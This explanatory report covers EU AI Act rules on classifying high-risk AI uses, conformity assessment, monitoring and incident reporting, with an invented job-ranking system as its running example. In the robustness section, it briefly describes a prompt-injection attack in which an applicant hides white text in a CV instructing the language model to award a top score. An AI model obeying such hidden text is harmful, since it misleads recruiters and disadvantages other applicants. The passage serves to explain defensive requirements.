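# Impact assessment, conformity assessment and monitoring of high-risk AI uses

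## What is checked, by whom and when

Many governments now require organisations to examine certain AI systems before using them, monitor them in use, and report serious harm to an authority. The rules cover consequential uses such as hiring, lending, welfare, policing and medicine. The European Union has the most detailed version in its AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which places stricter duties on systems it considers "high-risk" because of what people use them for. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

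An invented but ordinary case shows how the duties fit together. A software company builds a system that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. A retail chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs, and its recruiters invite the top-ranked applicants. In the EU this is a high-risk use. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the European Commission's draft guidance counts tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and that the employment category also covers freelancers and platform workers.

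The earliest check is an impact assessment, a documented study of whom the system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it, completed before the system is used. For the ranking system, the assessors would have to consider applicants who have foreign diplomas or who spent some years out of work because of illness or childcare, and whether a person ranked 900th can be reconsidered. The answers depend on who applies for warehouse work in that region and on what the chain does with the list, so no general standard contains them.

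A conformity assessment is narrower. The Act sets requirements for every high-risk system on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible evidence into controls and tests. Controls concern procedures and safeguards, such as whether a recruiter can override the ranking and whether the system keeps a log. Tests measure behaviour, such as whether the system's confidence scores match how often it is right. Neither can replace the other, since a recruiter may, for example, be able to override the ranking but never do so.

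Both checks describe the system as it was when they were carried out. Suppose that a year later most applicants write their CVs with a chatbot. The scores relied partly on wording that no longer distinguishes one applicant from another, so the ranking gets worse even though nobody has changed the software. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or setting that affects how well it performs. Monitoring is meant to catch it. The Act requires the software company to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find out whether anything needs correcting. The retail chain has a smaller monitoring duty.

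Incident reporting brings in an authority when a system has failed badly. Article 3 defines a serious incident as any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to serious harm to property or the environment, or to a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the breach of rights is likely to apply to a system that ranks job applicants, and it is harder to notice than a car crash. An applicant ranked last because of her age sees only a rejection letter. The Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* describes a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in such a decision, but one explanation will not reveal a pattern across four thousand applicants. Someone has to compare outcomes between groups, so a duty to report this kind of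 harm achieves little without monitoring.

In practice the stages repeat. Canadian federal departments that automate decisions must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, at the start of the design phase. They must complete it again before the system goes live, to check that the answers still match what they built. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

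### What the provider knows and what the deployer knows

Under the Act, the software company is the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a ranking system for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

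The system's intended purpose connects them. This is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an assessor judges the ranking software only as a means of ranking certain applicants under certain conditions. If the instructions require recruiters to read every application and a branch manager rejects the lower half unread, that use falls outside the intended purpose, but it may still be what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse.

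The provider writes these documents, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult to use them to avoid the rules. A clause in the terms of service that excludes recruitment does not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote using the system for that purpose. If a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything, without consistent limits, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

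The provider and the deployer know different things about the system. The provider knows which data it used for training, which tests it ran and where the results were poor. It does not know that the chain stops reading applications at rank 200, that half the applicants in one town learned the local language as adults, or which of the people hired turned out to be good at the work. *Recital 93* of the Act (recitals are the explanatory statements at the head of an EU law) concludes that deployers are best placed to understand the concrete use, and so may identify significant risks that the developer did not foresee. However, the deployer usually cannot examine how the system it has bought works internally.

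The Act therefore requires providers and deployers to inform each other. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work, a duty that *Recital 72* justifies by the opacity and complexity of some systems. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, tell the provider what they learn. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. One weakness is that deployers monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a provider that did not foresee a problem will probably not have told them to look for it.

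Under the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A chain that adapted a general office assistant to rank CVs could therefore take on a provider's duties without having the original developer's test results. The AI Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

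### Who carries out the check, and who can refuse

An organisation can assess its own system, or an independent body or regulator can assess it. Self-assessment is usual. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and in the EU the provider of the ranking system would carry out its own conformity assessment. According to *Recital 125*, in the European Commission's edition, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but the risks here are different. The Act therefore limits third-party assessment outside regulated products to biometric systems, "at least in an initial phase". This argument concerns whether certifiers were ready, and gives no reason to think that providers judge their own systems well.

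When EU law requires an outside assessor, it is normally a notified body, an organisation that a state has designated for the purpose and that the provider pays. Assessment by a regulator is rarer. If a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, needs an outside assessor, the Act assigns a market surveillance authority, a public body that usually checks products already on the market. The AI Omnibus also makes the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, responsible for the third-party assessment of some high-risk systems, such as those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. But the Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. Regulators more often get involved later. Market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's conclusions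 about its own system and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

A duty to assess also differs from a duty to obtain approval, because an organisation that only has to assess decides for itself after doing the study, while one that needs approval can be refused. Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, requires approval when police use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, such as face recognition on stored video. They must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except when making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use.

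Nobody holds a comparable power over the retail chain. Conformity assessment comes closer to approval, because a provider may not lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements. But when the provider assesses its own system, nobody else can refuse it before the sale, and the provider has an interest in selling.

### Proportionality

Lawmakers try to scale these duties to the severity and likelihood of harm, a principle called proportionality. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Recital 26*, in the European Commission's edition, says the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. Most software is not subject to the stricter duties. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* gives spam filters and personalised product suggestions as examples of applications with few or no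 obligations.

The Act sorts uses into tiers by law and does not specify how to combine probability with severity. Canada calculates a system's level from a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that reaches 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score, and the result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, the department passes the threshold, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact". With 61, the system stays at Level III. The level determines the kind of peer review and the extent of human involvement that the department has to provide. When the answer to a question is unknown, the Government of Canada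 tells departments to select the option with the lowest score, which is odd given the assessment's purpose, because an unknown answer about risk then makes the system look safer.

Laws use exemptions as well as tiers. The retail chain is exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, which does not extend to ordinary private employers. *Recital 96* (European Commission edition) lists public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and certain other deployers such as banks and insurers. A town council that used the same software to rank applicants for gardening jobs would have to do the assessment, although applicants stand to lose much the same thing in both cases.

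The AI Omnibus lets small and medium-sized providers, and firms somewhat above that size, submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This kind of proportionality depends on the size of the firm rather than the size of the harm, even though ten people can write software that sorts a million applicants. The legislators seem to have recognised this problem, because they also require every provider, whatever its size, to keep the degree of rigour needed for its system to comply.

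Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards (European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance). The AI Omnibus confirms that adding a high-risk AI system to the product does not by itself remove this option, provided the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

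### Where the duties came from

Most of these procedures predate AI regulation. The impact assessment goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to follow a process but does not require particular results, so an agency may find that a project will do damage and still go ahead.

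Conformity assessment comes from EU product law. In 1985 the member states adopted the New Approach, under which legislation would state only the essential safety requirements, standards bodies would work out the technical details, and products made to those standards would be presumed to comply. The model developed around goods such as toys and machinery, whose dangers are mostly physical and whose design doesn't change after sale. A system that ranks job applicants poses mostly non-physical dangers, and its design can change after sale.

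Incident reporting under the AI Act follows the vigilance systems for medical devices, which oblige manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act adds breaches of fundamental-rights law, which the device rules do not cover. But its definition includes only incidents that led to death or serious harm, while the EU's current Medical Device Regulation also includes those that might have. The Act therefore leaves out near misses, which often reveal a problem before it causes serious harm.

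The rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act most closely resembles the data protection impact assessment in Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. An organisation must carry out a data protection assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The retail chain may well have to do one for its ranking system, even though the AI Act exempts it from the rights assessment. When deployers must do both, the AI Omnibus allows the rights assessment to include parts of the data protection assessment or refer to them.

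Whether all this protects the applicant in 900th place is a separate question, and different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of it. Theory can show under what conditions an early or late check is worth having. Published assessments and audits show what organisations write down when the law requires it, and experiments can test whether human overseers catch a system's errors. For problems that appear only in use, the best evidence comes from the records of deployed medical devices and automated vehicles, and from investigations of welfare systems that went wrong. Surveys and cost estimates indicate how ready organisations are and what compliance might cost them.

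## How EU law decides which AI uses are high-risk

Under the AI Act, the provider must decide whether its own system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service. Market surveillance authorities can check that decision afterwards. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk either through product safety law or through a list of uses. If it qualifies through neither, the high-risk duties don't apply, however much harm the system might do.

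### Regulated products and listed uses

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The other route runs through Annex III, which names eight areas and, within each, a closed set of uses. Working in one of the areas is not enough, because the system's intended purpose has to match a use on the list. The European Commission's draft guidelines go through all of them. One use from each area shows the range:

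- Biometrics: finding a fugitive in station camera footage by comparing people's gait with a stored profile.
- Critical infrastructure: acting as a safety component in the supply of water.
- Education and training: scoring exams.
- Employment: sorting CVs for a recruiter.
- Essential private and public services: working out the credit score of someone who wants a loan.
- Law enforcement: evaluating the reliability of evidence.
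- Migration, asylum and border control: helping officials examine asylum applications.
- Justice and democratic processes: influencing the outcome of an election or referendum.

Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and treats the permitted cases as high-risk.

### The exemption for minor tasks

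Some software falls within a use listed in Annex III but does very little. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt such a system if it meets any one of four conditions. The exemption does not cover regulated products.

The system may perform a narrow procedural task. Under the European Commission's draft, this includes software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for and software that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. If the software labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, the task is no longer procedural.

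The system may improve work a person has already finished. For example, it may flag contradictions in a decision an official has written, or make the wording clearer. Software that proposes a substantially different decision does more than improve the original.

The system may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. For example, a school could run a program over a teacher's finished marks to find any that don't fit the teacher's usual grading. This condition gives the software a larger role than the other conditions do, because its output can lead someone to change a mark. The draft therefore requires that the marking be complete, that the software only compare marks, and that a person properly review the case before any mark is changed.

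The system may instead do preparatory work before the assessment starts, such as looking up the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer. If it recommends refusing the claim, that recommendation is already part of the assessment.

The Commission wants authorities to read all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it does not add a separate test of how dangerous the system is. A system that meets one of the conditions and does not materially influence the decision can be classified as not high-risk even if some risk remains.

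A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, because profiling rules out the exemption. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The rule does not apply to unlisted uses, so an online shop can profile its customers without running a high-risk system. In the draft's examples, a tool that searches anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias is exempt, but a tool that looks for similar signs and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics is high-risk because it profiles them.

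A provider can claim an exemption without an authority's approval. The provider writes an assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, identify the listed use it falls under and the exemption condition it meets, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider keeps this assessment ready for the authorities and registers the system in an EU database. If an authority later disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

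In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but Parliament and the Council refused. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability but shortens the form. Providers still have to enter the condition they rely on, but no longer a summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption or the member states where they sell the system. An outsider can therefore find out that a company considers its recruitment software "preparatory", but not why. The reasons stay in the company's files until an authority asks for them, and authorities now have less information when deciding whose files to request.

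### What the AI Omnibus changed for products

The product route depends heavily on how the law defines "safety component". The original definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not define "safety function". The legislators thought this could classify more systems as high-risk than the risks justified. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The European Union also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

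The exclusion is limited, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component, whatever its purpose. For example, an office lift might use software to predict where people will call it and send empty cars to the busiest floors. If the software failed, people would wait longer, so this is a convenience function. If the same software also controlled how fast the doors close, a failure could injure someone, so it would be a safety component even if the provider had sold it as a time-saver. The new wording applies throughout the Act, so it also affects the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, which covers safety components.

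A smaller change is that products no longer meet the condition for the product route if they need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to avoid overlapping rules. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, and the product law is supposed to include the requirements for AI. An AI system that stops a factory robot when a worker comes too close can still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's detailed duties will be in the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add these duties, including those on monitoring and incident reporting, so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Whether workers get the same protection depends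 on how well the Commission carries over the Act's requirements.

Particular requirements of the AI Act may also be limited for products that remain in Section A if existing product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### How the Commission would read the test

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. It evidently extended the consultation, since McCann FitzGerald gave the end date as 23 June and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version yet. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) included a draft template for the rights assessment among the developments it listed, but no final classification guidelines.

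Under the draft, a system's intended purpose usually decides whether it is high-risk. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it, and a customer's misuse does not by itself change the provider's classification. For general-purpose systems, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes, and it is most willing to find a high-risk purpose where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Such uses are feasible and foreseeable for practically every large chat assistant now on sale, so providers would have to exclude those uses clearly and consistently in all their materials or accept the duties for high-risk systems.

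Adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The human role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is a background-check tool that labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews each file, but a busy employer may push the "high risk" applicants down the list before anyone opens their files.

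For agentic systems, in which several AI components take linked actions towards a goal, the Commission assesses the components together. The software company might split its ranking system into one agent that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that ranks the applicants. The extracting agent might count as procedural on its own, but the three together influence who gets an interview, so they count as a single high-risk system.

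Whether an AI tool that writes job descriptions is high-risk can depend on who determines the required qualifications. If a human recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the AI only turns them into text, the Commission would exempt the tool because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the AI works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, the tool is high-risk because it helps decide who can apply successfully. The two tools might still produce advertisements that look identical.

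### The ranking system and a CV reformatter

The job-application system from the previous section is easy to classify. It meets the Act's definition of an AI system because it infers from CVs how to produce scores. A spreadsheet that adds up points under rules fixed by a recruiter would probably not meet it, even if it rejected just as many people. The system is not part of a regulated product, so the Annex I route does not apply. But Annex III lists AI for recruitment or selection, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's draft counts such ranking tools as high-risk even if recruiters may override them.

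The system meets none of the four conditions. Ranking people is not a narrow procedural task, and no recruiter has finished an assessment that the software could improve or compare with earlier ones. The work is not preparatory either, because a score is already an evaluation of the applicant. Even if the system met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it predicts how well each applicant would do a job, which is profiling.

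If the company instead sold a simpler program that converts every CV into the same layout and stores names, dates and degrees in a searchable database, the program would still fall within the listed use because it analyses job applications, but the draft exempts this kind of tool. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Either condition is enough for the exemption, so the error doesn't change the result.) The company would have to write its assessment and register the program, but would have no further high-risk duties.

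The program could lose the exemption if an update made the database show the "best matches" first, because it would then be evaluating candidates. The exemption may also depend on where the output goes. The draft reserves it for functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A reformatter would keep the exemption if recruiters read its output themselves, but probably not if it was built to supply the ranking system.

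Exempt software that reformats job applications can still harm applicants. If it fails to recognise a foreign diploma and leaves the field blank, a recruiter who searches for that qualification will never see the applicant. The draft exempts software that sorts degrees into standard categories as long as it attaches no evaluative weight to them, but a wrong category can exclude an applicant as effectively as a low score.

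### Is a list the right way to do this?

One objection to Annex III is that a list of uses includes harmless systems and misses harmful ones. The draft guidelines give some support to both parts of this objection. The tool that checks hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters is high-risk, although its purpose is to keep recruitment consistent. A website that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with odd jobs is also high-risk. The Commission argues that such rankings can decide who gets work, which is a fair point about people who live off the platform but less persuasive for those who only take occasional jobs.

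The omissions seem more serious. Annex III covers pricing in life and health insurance but not in home or motor insurance. It covers a person's credit score, but under the draft it does not cover an assessment of a baker who personally backs a loan to her own company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A system that suggests vacancies to a jobseeker is high-risk if an employment agency runs it, but not if the jobseeker runs it herself. Emotion recognition is covered only when it uses biometric data, which the Commission takes to include how a person types but not the content of the text. By that reasoning, a companion chatbot that infers a user's mood from their voice would be covered, but one that infers it from the content of written messages would not.

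Defenders of the list can reply that it is predictable. A company can look up its product before spending money on development, and the answer is the same in all 27 member states. A general test of "significant risk" would cover the baker and the chatbot, but providers would have to estimate the risk of their own products, and they have a reason to underestimate it. Canada's questionnaire, which scores each system separately, has a similar problem.

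It is unclear how predictable the list is. The draft guidelines on Annex III run to nearly 150 pages, and many of their examples depend on whether a system "materially" or "meaningfully" influences a decision. Later surveys in this field show that many firms are still unsure how their systems should be classified. The exemption also brings back some of the self-interested judgement that the list was meant to avoid, though the provider has to judge the system's task, which an outsider can check more easily than its risk.

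The other reply is that the Commission can correct the list. It must review Annex III every year, and Article 7 allows it to add uses by delegated act, a faster procedure in which Parliament and the Council can object but do not negotiate the text. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if overall protection does not fall, and amend the conditions for the exemption. The power to add uses deals reasonably well with gaps inside the eight areas. For example, home insurance could probably join life and health insurance under essential private services if the Commission showed that the risk was at least as great as that of uses already listed.

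The Commission cannot use Article 7 to create a ninth area. If companion chatbots proved seriously harmful and fitted none of the existing areas, legislators would have to amend the Act itself. The original law took about three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Omnibus took just over eight months, but legislators were trying to postpone duties that were about to begin.

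## Conformity assessment in the EU before a system is sold or used

The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and that the company runs the quality management system described in Article 17. The software company that sells the job-application ranking system would do this by examining its own documents. Some providers of biometric systems, and many manufacturers of regulated products, need an outside assessor. The EU expected all of them to rely on European technical standards, but most of those standards are unfinished.

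### What the provider has to show

The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, starts with risk management. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then design out risks as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers, or train them where appropriate. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not define "acceptable". The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if a retail chain using recruitment software employs too few recruiters to read the applications, the software provider can warn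 against that but does not have to solve it.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the system, so a model trained on office hires in Munich would need other data before it ranked warehouse applicants in rural Spain. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, which can require sensitive information. For example, to find out whether a system marks down disabled applicants, the provider needs to know which applicants are disabled. The Act allows providers to process such information if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and if they keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The AI Omnibus moved this permission into a new Article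 4a, which already applies, so that providers can start checking for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

Most of the evidence goes into the technical documentation required by Article 11 and itemised in Annex IV. It covers the system's design, data, testing, oversight measures and risk management, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must finish it before selling the system, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 12 also requires the system to be able to log events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

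The next two requirements concern the deployer's staff. Article 13 requires instructions that describe what the system is for, how accurate it is, and which circumstances could make it less accurate or create risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard a score, and stop the system. The design must also help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

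Article 15 also requires the system to withstand errors and attacks. For example, an applicant could attack a ranking system by hiding white text in a CV that instructs the language model to give a top score. The Act mentions inputs designed to make a model fail and attempts to corrupt the training data.

Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system that covers thirteen things, including procedures for testing, data management, changes to the AI system and incident reporting, and a record of which managers are responsible for what. The effort may be proportionate to the firm's size. The AI Omnibus extends the option of a simplified quality management system, previously meant for the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises.

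### Accuracy, a requirement without a number

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms. So the developer has to decide what accuracy means for its own system.

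The company must first decide what counts as a correct answer for the ranking system. It could define a good applicant as one whom recruiters would have invited in the past, but then a system can score very well by reproducing the recruiters' prejudices. It could instead use applicants who turn out to be good at the job, but it has performance data only on the people the chain hired.

The choice of metric matters just as much. Suppose the company tests the system on 1,000 old applications, and a panel of recruiters considers 100 of the applicants well qualified. The system shortlists 100 people, of whom 70 are well qualified. It has sorted 940 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, so the company can declare an accuracy of 94%, but a program that rejected everyone would reach 90%. The company could instead declare a recall of 70% from the same test, meaning that the system found 70% of the well-qualified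 applicants.

An overall figure can also hide a difference between groups. Say 100 of the 1,000 applicants have foreign diplomas and 10 of these are well qualified. The system shortlists three people from this group, all of them well qualified. Its accuracy is 93% for applicants with foreign diplomas and 94% for everyone else, which looks fair. Yet it finds only 30% of the well-qualified applicants with foreign diplomas, compared with 74% of the others. The accuracy figures barely differ because most applicants in both groups are not well qualified, and the system rejects nearly all of those.

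The company must then choose the metrics and thresholds for testing the system. Article 9 requires it to do this before testing, so it can't change them after seeing the results, but it can still choose easy thresholds. It could reasonably compare the system with a tired recruiter or with last year's version, and these comparisons may give different results.

The Act restrains these choices, mainly by making the provider explain them. Under Annex IV, the provider must explain in the technical documentation why the metrics suit the system and state how accurate the system is for particular groups. An authority that read the documentation could ask why the company had ignored recall. The retail chain is in a weaker position, because the provider has to include the performance for particular groups in the instructions only "when appropriate".

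A fixed number would not have worked much better, because the same article applies to exam scoring, credit scoring and tumour detection, and a number that suited one would not suit another. The Act instead asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards could narrow the choices for each kind of system, but they may still leave the level open. For example, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

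### Who does the assessment

Most systems on the Annex III list go through internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. Annex VI does not require any tests beyond those the provider has already run, or a review by anyone outside the company.

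Annex VII, the procedure with a notified body, is much more demanding. The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have failed. If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product, and the notified body carries out periodic audits during that time.

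A provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. Standards for most of the requirements do not yet exist, so in practice providers do not yet have this choice.

Manufacturers of regulated products still follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added to it. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays would go to the notified body that already assesses it as a medical device. That body would also check the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system, with much the same access to data and models as under Annex VII. Under the AI Omnibus, the provider of a system that is both a regulated product and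 a listed use follows the product procedure.

A market surveillance authority can let a provider sell a particular system before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, but only if the authority concludes that the system meets the requirements. The Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III by delegated act. It would have to consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies, so a shortage of notified bodies could leave providers assessing their own systems even if internal control worked badly.

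### From the technical file to the CE marking

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how recruitment software of this kind usually works. One component extracts facts from the CV and the job description, and another converts them into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The system then scores each applicant by how closely the CV matches the job description, or uses a language model to generate a score directly, and produces a shortlist for the recruiters. The researchers, some of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of questions that a developer can answer while building such a system.

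Conformity assessment is hardest when the software company uses another firm's language model, because the company is responsible for the whole system, including a model whose training data it has never seen. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the company may be unable to gather the evidence it needs if the model's developer discloses too little. They add that this also harms the deployer and the applicant, because the company cannot help a recruiter oversee a model it cannot explain.

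The Act requires the company and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus makes breaches punishable by a fine. That should help, although a firm of ten people will have little influence over a large AI developer's terms.

Once the file is complete and the company has carried out internal control, it draws up a signed EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, lists any standards the company used, and states that the company issues it under its sole responsibility. It also states that the system complies with the Act and, because the system processes personal data, with EU data protection law. The company keeps the declaration for ten years.

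The company then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe. Software sold as an online service carries a digital version that users can reach easily, for instance through the interface. If a notified body has assessed the system, the body's identification number follows the marking. The ranking system would have no number, and few recruiters are likely to know this means that no notified body assessed it.

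Before the first sale, the company registers itself and the system in the EU database. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is sold, the declaration and the instructions for use. Providers of systems for policing, migration and border control submit less information, which goes into a section the public cannot see. A rejected applicant who looked up the ranking system could read the declared accuracy of 94% but might not find the 30% figure for people with foreign diplomas, since the technical documentation stays with the company.

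### When an update requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether it sells the modified system to new customers or only updates it for an existing one. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

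Changing the ranking system's colour scheme would not require a new assessment, but marketing the system for choosing which workers to dismiss would, because that changes its intended purpose. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one is harder to judge. If the first assessment did not plan for the replacement, the need for a new one depends on whether the replacement affects compliance, which the company can hardly know without repeating many of its tests. Under Annex VII, the provider must report such changes to the notified body, which decides whether they need a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself, and it would have to spend time and money on a new assessment.

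The Act lets providers of systems that keep learning in use plan changes in advance. The ranking system, for example, might adjust its scoring every month according to whom the chain hired. The company would describe in the technical documentation what may change and how it will keep the system compliant, such as by testing each new version and going back to the previous one if the new one performs worse. Changes within the plan are not substantial modifications. The Act does not specify how broad a plan may be. A plan that allowed almost any retraining would largely defeat the rule on substantial modifications, and an assessor should probably reject it, but under internal control the company that wrote the plan is also the assessor.

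If a system that ranks job candidates keeps learning while in use, and recruiters hire only from the top of its list, it learns mainly from its own earlier rankings and may reinforce its mistakes. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

Drift alone does not trigger a new assessment, because the provider has not changed the system.

### The missing standards

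Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into procedures that an engineer can follow. The Commission requests them, and CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, draft them in a joint committee. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, systems that follow the standard are presumed to conform, but only to the requirements it covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then document in detail how they comply by other means.

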